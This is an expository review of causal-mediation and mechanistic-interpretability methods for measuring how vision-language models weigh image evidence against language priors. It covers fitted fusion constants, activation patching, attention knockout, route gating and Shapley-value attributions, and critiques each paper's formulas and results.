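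The argument fails for both of Niu and colleagues' fusion functions. If the other two branches support an answer more than the constants that replace them, a higher question score makes that answer's indirect effect smaller. (For the simpler function, the effect is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c), which falls as z_q rises whenever z_v + z_k is greater than 2c.) "Fruit", which has a lower question score than a colour, would therefore have a larger effect than a colour with the same support from those branches. The context in the model's answers must come from the combined branch, which also receives the question, and not from keeping the question score in both terms of the subtraction.

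### The fitted constant

The constant c causes a bigger problem when the split is used as a measurement. It cancels out of the comparison when all the inputs are missing, but not when only the question is present. With the simpler fusion function, the question-only score is log σ(z_q + 2c). Because σ is curved, the gap between two answers depends on c.

Suppose the question branch scores "green" at −1 and "yellow" at +1, and the full run again favours "green" by 1. The full run doesn't contain c, so it stays the same while c varies:

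| Constant c | Direct language effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.96 | +2.96 |
| 0 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| +2 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

All three rows use the same model, photograph and question, yet the language bias is large in the first and negligible in the last. With the dim photograph, where the full run gives −1, the indirect effects would be +0.96, 0 and −0.96, so even the chosen answer depends on c. Only the sign of the direct effect is independent of c, because the question-only score always rises with z_q.

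Because c matters, Niu and colleagues fit it during training. They turn the full scores and the question-only scores into two probability distributions over the answers, then adjust c to bring the second as close as possible to the first. They reason that the two should be about equally concentrated on a few answers, since otherwise one would dominate the subtraction. This is sensible engineering, but it ties the size of the language effect to how confident the full model is on the training set. If the full model became more confident while the question branch stayed the same, the fit would tend to produce a larger language effect.

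(They also argue that very large and very small values of c both make the subtraction useless. This is right for large values with the simpler function. For very negative ones it seems to be a mistake, because log σ(x) approaches x and the gap between "green" and "yellow" approaches the full gap in the question branch.)

In Niu and colleagues' own tests, accuracy depended heavily on the no-input score. On VQA-CP v2, with a base model called S-MRL and the simpler fusion function, one shared constant gave 55.05% accuracy. Constants that followed the frequency of each answer in the training data gave 38.06%, about the same as the base model without any correction. A separate, freely learned constant for each answer gave 27.52%. The fitting procedure also doesn't always find a good value. When Niu and colleagues applied the idea to another earlier method, Learned-Mixin, the procedure missed the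 best constant, which improved accuracy by over 8 points.

The method is meant to debias answers, and for that purpose c needs no deeper meaning. It only has to rank the right answer first often enough, and accuracy on a dataset with shifted priors is a reasonable test of that. But reading −2 and +3 as the amounts of bias and evidence behind an answer is a mistake, because part of that result comes from c, which is a fitted constant.

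### Adding a visual shortcut

The direct path from the image to the answer soon caused visible errors. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a woman and a cat with the question "Is she eating?" Counterfactual VQA answers "cat" with high confidence. Subtracting the language effect removed the model's tendency to answer yes or no, so it named the most prominent object in the picture.

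Their method, Possible Worlds VQA, aims to remove both shortcuts. It also adds an unobserved variable to the graph for the experience of the people who wrote the dataset, which affects what they ask and how they answer. In the main formula, the question and the image both keep their actual values and only K changes:

indirect effect = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, z_v, z_k*).

This holds the mediator K fixed, in Pearl's sense, at its no-input value and subtracts the joint direct effect of question and image. This is the right correction in the cat example because the image branch's high score for "cat" appears in both terms and largely cancels.

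However, Vosoughi and colleagues give a different formula for producing answers. It switches off the image as well, subtracting h(z_q, z_v*, z_k*) exactly as Counterfactual VQA does. This still holds K fixed, but it leaves the visual shortcut in the result. The two formulas measure different effects, and Vosoughi and colleagues treat them as the same. Both also use the fitted constant c, so the effect sizes are no more trustworthy than before.

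Possible Worlds VQA still reports strong accuracy. With UpDn, it reached 59.06% on VQA-CP v2 and 53% on numerical questions, where the earlier method had scored 13%. Part of the improvement comes from a new fusion function. On a third base model, changing the fusion function raised numerical accuracy from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the subtraction raised it to 57.7%. Because the formulas are inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the second gain came from removing a visual bias or from removing a language bias more effectively.

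### Current models have no separate branches

Models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL process image tokens and text in the same layers, so they have no question-only branch and no single variable that corresponds to K. Estimating a natural direct effect therefore requires choosing an internal state as the mediator and holding it at the value it had before the input changed. Three methods from 2025 apply the language of causal graphs to such models, but none of them holds a mediator fixed in this way.

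Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, come closest in their notation. They write the output as Y(t, v, F(t, v)), where t is the text, v the image and F the result of fusing them. Their natural direct effect of the image is

Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v*, F(t, v*)),

where v* is an altered image. The text stays fixed, but F doesn't: the model recomputes it from the altered image. So this merely changes one input and lets everything downstream respond, which makes it a total effect of the image. A natural direct effect would need a run such as Y(t, v, F(t, v*)), in which the original image reaches the output directly while the fused state remains as it was with the altered one. If a run with the altered banana photograph gives the same −2 as the question alone, Li and colleagues' formula gives +1 − (−2) = +3. They would call this the *direct* effect of the image, and Niu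 and colleagues would call the same number the total *indirect* effect.

In practice, Li and colleagues move further from the definition by comparing internal vectors instead of outputs. For the image, they mask random parts of a picture and record how the vision encoder's internal vectors shift. For the text, they have a GPT model write false versions of captions and record the shift between true and false. For the two inputs together, they compare a black image with no image. They reduce each set of shifts, taken from 50 examples, to its main direction and add that direction to the model's internal vectors at every layer. As printed, the formula for text adds a shift from true captions towards false ones, which is presumably a sign error.

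The steering seems to reduce errors. On the hardest setting of POPE, a yes/no test about objects in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 went from 76.0% to 81.7%. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 harder questions, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 65% to 46%. It fell only to 50% when the directions were estimated from 100 examples instead of 50, but that is a difference of just four answers. These results support using the directions to steer the model, but they don't show that its errors came from a route that bypasses fusion, because nothing in the procedure isolates such a route.

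### Changing attention instead of the inputs

The other two methods leave the inputs alone and change the weights that attention uses to combine information from different positions, so they at least intervene on something between the input and the output.

*Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalMM, which keeps the image and question fixed and replaces the attention weights with random, uniform or reversed ones. In the vision encoder, it can also shuffle them. The effect of attention is the difference between the normal output and the output with the altered weights. CausalMM then adds a multiple of this difference to the normal scores, much as visual contrastive decoding does with a distorted image.

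This scheme includes no direct effect. It resembles a total indirect effect because the inputs stay on while the mediator changes. But a total indirect effect requires the new attention weights to be those the model produces when the image is absent, and random weights don't meet that requirement. In the aspirin example, using random weights is like giving the treated patient a random dose instead of the dose he would have taken untreated. The choice matters because Zhou and colleagues keep the replacement that works best, and they found that random weights improved accuracy most.

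They also present the priors as confounders (common causes of the attention weights and the output) and invoke back-door adjustment. This standard correction averages the result over all the values a confounder can take, weighted by how common each value is. A finished model has only one set of trained weights, so its priors don't vary. The decoding formula also contains no such average, so the adjustment has no visible role in the result.

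Averaged over three image collections, CausalMM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the hardest POPE setting from 76.0% to 80.4%, compared with 77.8% for visual contrastive decoding. Disturbing only the vision encoder's attention gave 78.6%, as did disturbing only the language model's attention. These equal gains could mean that the two sources contribute equally to the errors, but it seems at least as likely that contrasting a model with almost any damaged version of itself helps on this test.

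*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Owl, and is the only one of the three to describe attention as a mediator. Owl also keeps the inputs fixed. It runs the model once with more attention to image tokens and less to text, and once with the reverse. It then favours words that are more likely in the first run than in the second. The amount of adjustment depends on the ratio of the average attention to an image token to the average attention to a text token. Yu and colleagues found that this ratio tended to be lower when LLaVA-1.5 was naming an object that wasn't in the picture.

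That observation about hallucinations is useful, but the causal quantity the paper reports is odd. Its "total causal effect" scores each example +1 if the intervention reduces hallucination and −1 if it doesn't, then averages the scores. An intervention that changed nothing would score −1, whereas any ordinary causal effect would be 0. The result measures how often the intervention helps, not how much of an answer came from the image. There is also no natural direct effect to check, because every path from an input to the output in the paper's graph runs through attention, which makes the direct effect zero by assumption.

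Owl reduced hallucination more than CausalMM in their tests. Across 500 photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 47% with ordinary decoding to 36% with CausalMM and 26% with Owl. These are the best of 20 runs, so typical results are probably somewhat worse. A mediation analysis of the same descriptions would need one more run, in which the model receives the photograph but uses attention weights from a run without the photograph.

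## Tracing the evidence inside the network

A network's internal states are numbers, so a researcher can record a state in one run and write it into another. Running a model on a photograph with attention weights from a run without the photograph is one example. Researchers who use this technique argue that the mediator in a causal analysis should be a component of the network that anyone with access can overwrite, rather than a node in a causal diagram like Niu and colleagues' K.

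The component can be the whole vector at one position after one layer, or something smaller, such as an attention head. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own weights over the earlier positions and uses them to bring information from those positions to the current one.

### Copying a state between runs

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. In the bananas example, the source run and the target run use the same question, but the source run has a photograph of green bananas and the target run has a photograph of ripe ones. The researcher saves the internal states from the source run. The third run repeats the target run but replaces the state at one chosen place with the saved one, and the later layers compute from there. If the answer moves towards "green", the saved state carried information about the colour that the later layers used.

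Most studies report a restoration score:

R = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is usually a difference between two logits, here "green" minus "yellow". Suppose it is +1 in the source run, −3 in the target run and 0 in the patched run. Then R = (0 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The patch closed three quarters of the gap between the runs, but the logits for "green" and "yellow" are now only equal. Because a high score doesn't guarantee a new answer, researchers also report the flip rate, the share of examples in which the top answer changes.

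The score is a mediation effect in Pearl's sense. If the ripe photograph is x* and the green one is x, the numerator is Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)), the natural indirect effect through the patched component, and the denominator is the total effect. Copying in the opposite direction gives the total indirect effect. The two indirect effects are equal when the component's contribution adds to that of the rest of the network, so a difference between them indicates interaction.

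In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) credit a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues with bringing mediation analysis to language models. Vig and colleagues examined how components of GPT-2 carry gender bias. They argued for intervening on the network because finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

Palit and colleagues then built the first such tool for a vision-language model, BLIP. They corrupted the image by multiplying the vectors of all 577 patches by random noise, then restored clean states one at a time. On 200 questions about colour, restoring a state made a clear difference only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. BLIP may not use the image until those layers, or they may override earlier ones. The second seems more likely because the question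 encoder receives the image again at every layer, so the corrupted image can undo an early restoration.

### Removing a component or cutting a connection

Patching tests whether a state is sufficient to restore an answer, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or an average and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. An average is usually safer, since a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

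In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced image tokens with an average token computed from a large photograph collection. Replacing the tokens that covered an object, about 8% of the image, cut the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 7B named it from 58% to 19%, while replacing a random 8% cut it only to 57%. Part of this result follows from the choice of images, because the researchers kept only objects that the models stopped reporting once an image editor had painted them out. Less predictably, replacing only the inside of each object and leaving a rim one token wide lowered the rate by under 3 points. The rim was apparently enough to identify most objects, although small objects have hardly any inside to replace.

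Attention knockout cuts a connection between positions but leaves the attention head in place. A head scores every earlier position, then converts the scores into weights. The researcher sets the scores for the image positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the current position gets nothing directly from the image. The remaining weights still add up to one, so a knockout also increases the weights on the other positions.

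### Heads that supply the usual answer

Lietzow and colleagues combined patching and ablation on 469 recoloured images, in five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. They gave the model the same image under two prompts, one asking what colour the strawberry is "here" and the other what colour it "usually" is. They copied the output of each attention head at the last position from one run to the other, in both directions. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had unusually large effects, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Some moved the answer towards the source run's answer, and a smaller group moved it away.

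Lietzow and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the first group of heads with zeros. By their lists, this group makes up only 1.6–3.8% of all heads. On "usually" questions, 68–96% of answers flipped from the object's normal colour to the displayed one. On "here" questions, only 0.8–7.5% flipped from the displayed colour to the normal one. Removing the second group had little effect in most models. They conclude that models answer from the image by default, and answer from the prior only when a small set of heads overrides that default.

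The analysis covers only the images that a model answered as expected under both prompts, which were between 73 and 212 of the 467, depending on the model. The heads it identifies therefore explain how a model succeeds in giving the usual colour when asked for it. The study can't show what happens when a model shown green bananas answers "yellow", which is the error that matters most for grounding.

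The asymmetry also depends on how Lietzow and colleagues found the heads. Comparing "here" with "usually" selects heads that respond to the wording, so it isn't surprising that removing them damages answers to one of the wordings. As a check, they kept the prompt fixed, varied the image, and repeated the selection. Removing the new heads flipped 1.8–40.6% of image-based answers. They compare this with the 68–96% from the main experiment and conclude that image-based answers are more robust. But within the check, three of the five models lost more image-based answers than prior-based ones, by 41% to 1% in the smallest Qwen model. Still, no set of heads they removed destroyed most of the image-based answers.

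*Process then Retrieve* (2026) is consistent with that check. It removed the 50 heads that contributed most to visual attention in PaliGemma-3B, and the captions fell back on generic language. Answering from the image also requires working heads, so whether the image or the language prior looks like the default depends partly on what the researcher removes.

The heads do not seem to be specific to colour questions. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of odd images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and recovered 66 of the 74 heads in the first group. Removing the heads found in this second search flipped 38–59% of prior-based answers and 4–14% of image-based ones, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

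In some models, removing heads one at a time would have missed most of this effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 85% of the examples that flipped when the whole group was removed did not flip when any single head was removed. Tests without the image have the same redundancy problem.

Studies that look for important heads by where they attend also have too few controls. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to a known image region in twelve slightly different ways. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their top 100 heads. When attention was measured from a different part of the text, such as the words of the question instead of the last position, the rankings shared a median of only 49.

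They then tested each set against random heads from the same layers. Cutting the two best sets off from the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while cutting off random sets had almost no effect. No set they found using the last position's attention beat its random controls. Forcing heads to attend to a chosen region was a much worse test. None of the twelve sets changed answers more than random heads did, and the scores of single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with one random set could have supported almost any conclusion.

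### Encoded but not followed

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) do include the errors in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They gave ten models, of 7 to 72 billion parameters, 493 images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The models favoured the displayed colour over the usual one in 58–96% of cases. They asked whether, in the remaining cases, the model never encodes the displayed colour or encodes it but answers with the usual one anyway.

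They compared each model's internal vectors for the blue banana with its vectors for an ordinary one. If weak encoding caused the failures, the distance between the two should be smaller when the model failed. It was about the same, with the ratio of the distance in successes to the distance in failures ranging from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the displayed colour from the vectors. A tenth of the way through the network, the classifiers already scored above 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their confidence was about the same on successes and failures.

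This is good evidence against the idea that the models simply fail to detect odd colours. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues propose the gap between the two colours' logits at the last layer as a better predictor, but their result is less impressive. Across seven models, the gap correlated at 0.85 with the rate of following the image. But they define following the image as the displayed colour having the higher logit at that layer, so a strong correlation is close to guaranteed.

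Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing or Knowing?* by reconstructing images from the models' image tokens. They tested three models that score near zero when asked to count the legs of animals with the wrong number of legs. A decoder trained only on real photographs redrew each animal from the last layer's image tokens alone, and human judges found that 93–98% of the drawings still had the wrong number of legs. No later layer uses these tokens, so the test shows only that the information survived, not that it was ever in a form the model could use to count.

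Asking the model questions can also locate the failure, though less precisely. Fang and colleagues did this with their fill-in-the-blank task, where the women on the beach are playing soccer and the men volleyball. They compared cases in which the image corrected a wrong text-only answer with cases in which the model kept it. The model scored about 10 points lower in the second group on questions about whether soccer was present and who was playing what, and 34 points lower on questions that required it to reject a false pairing, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" They conclude that excluding misleading cues is a critical stage in how language bias emerges, although they place its origin in the language prior. However, the correct answer was "yes" to all the presence and pairing questions and "no" to all the false-pairing questions, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce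 some of the same pattern.

### Why the last position matters in one study and not in another

To find out which states affect the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues first looked for the layer at which the displayed colour overtakes the usual one. They used the logit lens, which turns the last position's vector at each layer into word scores, as though the network ended there. The crossover came 36–71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. They then ran nine models on 100 blue-banana cases each, replacing states at the crossover layer with states from the ordinary image.

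Patching every position at once flipped 60–84% of answers to the usual colour, while patching only the last position flipped 0–1%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-position patching, the standard method for text models, fails for vision-language models. But Lietzow and colleagues patched only the last position and, from a certain layer on, flipped more than half of the answers in every model.

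The two studies vary different inputs. In the main experiment by Lietzow and colleagues, both runs use the same image but differ in whether the question asks for "here" or "usually". The network has to carry that difference from a few words to the last position, where it produces the answer, so a patch there captures it. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment, the question stays the same and the runs differ in a colour spread over many image tokens. If a researcher replaces only the last vector halfway through the network, later layers can read the blue again from the image positions. Li and colleagues' results fit this account, since they also varied the instruction while keeping the image fixed, and patching at the last position worked.

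The effect of patching also depends on the layer. The network computes its answer from the last position's final vector, so patching that vector at the last layer must reproduce the source run's answer, whatever the researcher varied. When Lietzow and colleagues varied the image in their check, last-position patching worked in a range of layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network. A flip rate of 0–1% therefore means that the colour had not yet reached the last position in a form that determined the answer, not that the position is unimportant in this kind of model.

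Neither the whole-sequence result nor the absence of flips in the other direction can confirm that the chosen layer has a special role. In these models, the layers after the patch receive only the states at the patched layer. Replacing all of those states makes the rest of the run identical to the run on the ordinary image, at least for the first word of the answer. The same answers would therefore have flipped at any layer, and the 60–84% is just the total effect of swapping the images.

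Patching only the image tokens flipped 51–84% of answers, while patching only the text tokens flipped 0–2%, so at that depth the image tokens still held most of the colour information that the answer depended on. The smaller Qwen2-VL is a partial exception because 25 of its flips required patching both. Patching every position flipped its answer in 82 cases, patching only the image tokens flipped it in 57, and patching only the text tokens flipped it in none.

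Correcting a conflict works poorly at the layer where it becomes visible. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between vectors for recoloured and ordinary images and added it at every position. At the best early layer, this made InternVL2 follow the displayed colour 3.4 points more often, and a more selective version gained 3.8 points. Near the crossover, neither version gained more than 0.3 points. The early gains are also small, and they come from the best of five layers on 293 images.

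### A visual route and a text route in each head

Patching needs a second input to copy from. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, avoid this by dividing each head's output within a single run. A head's output at the current position is a weighted sum over all the positions it attends to, and a sum can be split into any two groups of terms:

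O = Σ α_j v_j (image positions) + Σ α_j v_j (text positions) = O_vis + O_txt

Here α_j is the attention weight on position j, and v_j is the vector the head takes from it. The split is exact and, unlike Counterfactual VQA, needs no fitted constant. Cheng and colleagues multiply each part by a switch, so the head outputs g_vis·O_vis + g_txt·O_txt, with both switches normally at 1.

They then need a score ℓ for the model's current decision. For yes/no questions it is log p(yes) − log p(no), and for descriptions it is the log-probability of the current word. Writing ℓ(g_vis, g_txt) for the score with one head's switches set and the rest of the network running normally, the effects of the two routes are

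- Δ_vis = ℓ(1, 1) − ℓ(0, 1)
- Δ_txt = ℓ(1, 1) − ℓ(1, 0)

A positive effect means that the route supports the decision. The Visual Reliance Index compares their sizes:

VRI = |Δ_vis| / (|Δ_vis| + |Δ_txt| + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a kitchen photograph contains no fork, but the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is one, with ℓ = 0.60. Switching off one head's visual route raises ℓ to 0.64, and switching off its text route lowers it to 0.44. Then Δ_vis is −0.04, Δ_txt is +0.16, and the index is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. Through this head, the image slightly weakens the wrong answer and the text strengthens it by more, a pattern Cheng and colleagues regard as the hallmark of a hallucination. The index alone wouldn't reveal this pattern because it ignores the signs of Δ_vis and Δ_txt. A head with the same Δ_txt but a Δ_vis of +0.04, whose image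 route weakly supported "yes", would also score 0.2.

Measuring these effects exactly takes two extra runs per head. A model with 7 billion parameters has about a thousand heads, so it would need about two thousand extra runs for every word. Cheng and colleagues instead compute the gradient G of ℓ with respect to the head's output, which shows how ℓ responds to small changes in that output. They estimate Δ_vis as the dot product of G with O_vis, and estimate Δ_txt the same way. One forward run and one gradient computation cover every head. The estimate assumes that ℓ keeps changing at the same rate until the route is fully off, so it can be wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear.

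This measures reliance better than the share of attention that goes to the image, which Owl and several other methods use. A head can attend heavily to the image but take vectors from it that don't affect the decision or that cancel out. The share also rises when the scores for text positions fall, even if nothing about the image has changed. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found are an independent example. In Qwen and LLaVA, their share of attention on the image was about 20 percentage points higher for "here" than for "usually". In PaliGemma it was high under both prompts, although removing the heads had just as large an effect.

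To reduce hallucinations, Cheng and colleagues pick the heads with the lowest index among those whose two routes disagree, and turn down only their text routes. The results are strong for a method that requires no training. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an invented object fell from 53% to 34%, and the captions still mentioned as many real objects. On the hardest setting of POPE, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 82.8% to 87.0%. Generating each word takes about 2.3 times as long.

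The results support the method better than they support its explanation of hallucination. Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on one kind of disagreement at a time. When they applied it only to the supposed hallmark pattern, where the text supports the word and the image opposes it, 34.7% of captions had an invented object. When they applied it only to the opposite pattern, the figure was 35.2%. If the first pattern were the main cause of hallucinations, leaving it alone should have raised the figure by far more than one percentage point. Perhaps turning down the text routes of a few heads helps whether those routes support the word or oppose it.

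The text route may also contain more than the language prior, since a text position may already hold information from the picture by the middle of the network.

### Where a video enters the text

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found strong signs that text positions carry visual information. They used attention knockout on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Each test item has a video, a true description and a false one that differs in a small detail. For example, a girl is upset because of a cockroach in the true description and because of a loud noise in the false one. The 4,800 description pairs are in Italian and divided equally among spatial, causal and temporal details.

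The prompt contains the video, an instruction to choose the correct description, and the two descriptions as options A and B. Testa and colleagues blocked one part of the text at a time from attending to the video, in every layer at once. They then inserted each description as the model's response and compared the total log-probabilities. The table gives the share of choices that changed.

| Text blocked from the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
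|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Option A | 17.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| Option B | 15.0% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Instruction and both options | 26.4% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| Response | 8.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Visual information enters mainly at the answer options. Blocking the instruction and both options together from the video lowered accuracy by 11–16 points on these items, and removing the video altogether lowered it by 13–19. Blocking the response from the video changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so the response hardly needs direct access to the video if the options had it earlier. When Testa and colleagues blocked only certain words within the options, nouns were consistently among those with the largest effects.

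This seems to contradict Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who got almost no flips from patching text tokens. The difference in question format probably explains the discrepancy. A question about a banana's colour offers no description to compare with the picture, so the last position has to collect the colour directly from the image tokens. Patching at one layer also allows the colour to be retrieved again in later layers, which a knockout in every layer prevents. By the same reasoning, the finding about answer options may not hold for open questions.

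Temporal pairs didn't follow the pattern. The models did worse than chance on them even with the video, at 43% and 44%. Much of this comes from the wording. On the 523 pairs whose true description contains "while", Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 12% of the time without the video and 13% with it. A knockout can't reveal much about how the model uses the video on such pairs, because the video hardly affects its choices.

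### Switching between the image and the prior on request

If models encode the image but don't use it, an instruction might fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested this with 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge. For each image, they told models once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. A model gets credit only if it prefers the right answer both times, so one that always followed the image would score zero. The six models tested averaged 14.7%.

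Fine-tuning on one of the five kinds of question raised this to 52.7%, with large gains on some of the other kinds. Li and colleagues also learned a single direction at the last position and set it to one value for the image and another for the prior. This reached 37.7% in the original models without any instruction. A random direction at the same layers reached 5.9%, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the network arbitrarily. But they had to find the right layers in the fine-tuned models, because the original models followed both instructions on too few examples. Like Lietzow and colleagues, they located the mechanism in cases where it already works.

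The models mostly have trouble following the image. When Li and colleagues presented the same false fact in a sentence or in an image, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the image 45.7%. They could ignore either one about equally well, at 69%. The comparison is a little unfair to images because a sentence states the answer outright, but the overall gap between text and images grew with model size in all three model families.

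A model that answers correctly when asked to go by the image may still not be following the image. Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, describe a purple frog with a caption that calls it green. Asked to go by the image, the model answers "purple". They then make the frog orange and ask again. FLIP is the share of items on which the model is right both before and after an edit to the source it should follow. STAY is the share on which it remains right when only the other source changes.

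They tested three small models on four datasets. In all 12 model-dataset combinations, at least a tenth of the correct answers to image requests failed to follow the edit, and in 9, at least a quarter did. When the request was to follow the caption, fewer than a quarter failed in every combination. Some of the failures in the worst cases come from lucky guesses that accuracy had counted as correct. Gemma-3-4B was right on 33.6% of items in one dataset and passed FLIP on 15.0%, not far above the 11.3% chance that two independent attempts at that accuracy would both be right.

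Without any instruction, whether models followed the text or the image varied between models and sometimes between datasets. Gemma-3-4B followed the text more often than the image on all four datasets, while Qwen3.5-4B followed the text in 84% of conflicts on one dataset and the image in 70% on another. The image conflicted with a caption in these tests, not with the model's own prior, but the results are still a reason to doubt that "vision by default" describes these models in general. A method that always strengthens the image would therefore help Qwen3.5-4B on the first of those two datasets and do little on the second. Dassen and colleagues instead trained one new word for each source, changing only the word's vector. The new words gave better control than ordinary instructions, though fine-tuning a separate adapter for each source worked best overall.

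## Dividing credit when image and question act together

Cheng and colleagues never switch off both routes of a head at once, so they can't tell whether the effects of the two routes overlap. Measuring how much of an answer came from the image requires that information, because most visual questions need both inputs. A model given only a photograph of green bananas has no question to answer, and a model given only the question has to guess. Pearl's patient, who recovers only when he takes both the drug and aspirin, is a clearer case of the same problem. His recovery doesn't determine what percentage of it came from the drug. Anyone who wants that percentage, or the percentage of an answer "due to the image", has to adopt a convention for sharing the credit.

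### A fourth score for the bananas

The earlier calculation for the green bananas used three scores, each measuring the lead of "green" over "yellow": 0 with no input, −2 with the question alone and +1 in the full run. Niu and colleagues' model has separate branches, which makes a fourth run possible. This run switches off the question's direct path to the answer but keeps the mediated path on, so the question still directs the model to the bananas. Suppose this run gives +2.

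| | Mediated path off | Mediated path on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question path off | 0 | +2 |
| Direct question path on | −2 | +1 |

If the direct path comes on first, the language effect is −2 − 0 = −2. If it comes on second, the effect is +1 − 2 = −1. The mediated path likewise contributes +2 when it comes first and +3 when it comes second. The interaction, the part that appears only when both paths are on, accounts for the difference:

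(+1) − (−2) − (+2) + 0 = +1

Niu and colleagues report −2 for the direct path and +3 for the mediated path, which includes the whole interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method from medical statistics that keeps the interaction separate. The method, proposed by VanderWeele, splits the total effect into a controlled direct effect, a pure indirect effect and two kinds of interaction. One kind of interaction is zero here because the mediator's reference level is its no-input level. The controlled direct effect is −2, the pure indirect effect is +2 and the other interaction is +1, which add up to the total effect of +1.

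Turning these into percentages doesn't help much. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts the mediated interaction towards both the percentage mediated and the percentage due to interaction. For the bananas, these would be 300% and 100% respectively.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, treats the paths as players who join one at a time. It averages each player's contribution over every order of joining. With two players there are two orders, so the language effect is (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5 and the mediated effect is (2 + 3)/2 = +2.5. These also add up to +1. For n players, the value of player j is

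φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes j, |S| is the group's size, and v is the score with only that group present.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the method to speech recognition from sound and video, lists the four axioms that only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total.
- Symmetry: players with identical contributions get equal values.
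- Null player: a player who never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, so are its values.

The banana example shows why these axioms allow only one division of credit. Its scores are the sum of three simpler games. In the first, the direct path contributes −2 and the mediated path contributes nothing. In the second, the mediated path contributes +2 and the direct path contributes nothing. In the third, the score is 1 when both paths are on and zero otherwise. The null player axiom and efficiency give all the credit in the first two games to the path that contributes. In the third, the paths are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each half a point.

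### MM-SHAP

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) apply Shapley values to whole inputs. Each piece of text and each image patch is a player, and the score is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches a picture. They hide a piece of text by replacing it with a mask token and hide a patch by setting its pixels to zero. Since p players can form 2^p groups, they sample only 2p + 1 at random. They then sum the absolute Shapley values for each modality and report the text's share of the total.

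Comparing accuracy with and without the image can fail to detect that a model uses the image. A model may use the image but answer wrongly both with and without it. Or it may use a photograph of a dog to correctly report that a caption about a cat doesn't match, then also report a mismatch when the photograph is removed. In both cases the accuracy difference is zero.

On captions with small errors, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF, so the models don't all rely more on the same modality. All of these models predate today's chatbots. The share also depends on the example. For LXMERT, it was 36% on ordinary photographs with matching captions and 63% when the captions belonged to other photographs.

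Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extend the measure to models that generate text. For each generated token, they compute a Shapley value for every input and divide it by the sum of the absolute values across inputs. They then average the results over the generated tokens and compute the shares as before. The table gives their results for 100 questions from VQA v2.

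| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the models rely heavily on text and use the image more to explain an answer than to produce it. But the text share covers everything the text does, including specifying what to look for, so it doesn't measure the language prior alone. mPLUG-Owl3 got 86% of the questions right with a text share of 85%. The old question-only model that Goyal and colleagues tested got 41% on the same dataset, so mPLUG-Owl3 was very probably using the images a great deal.

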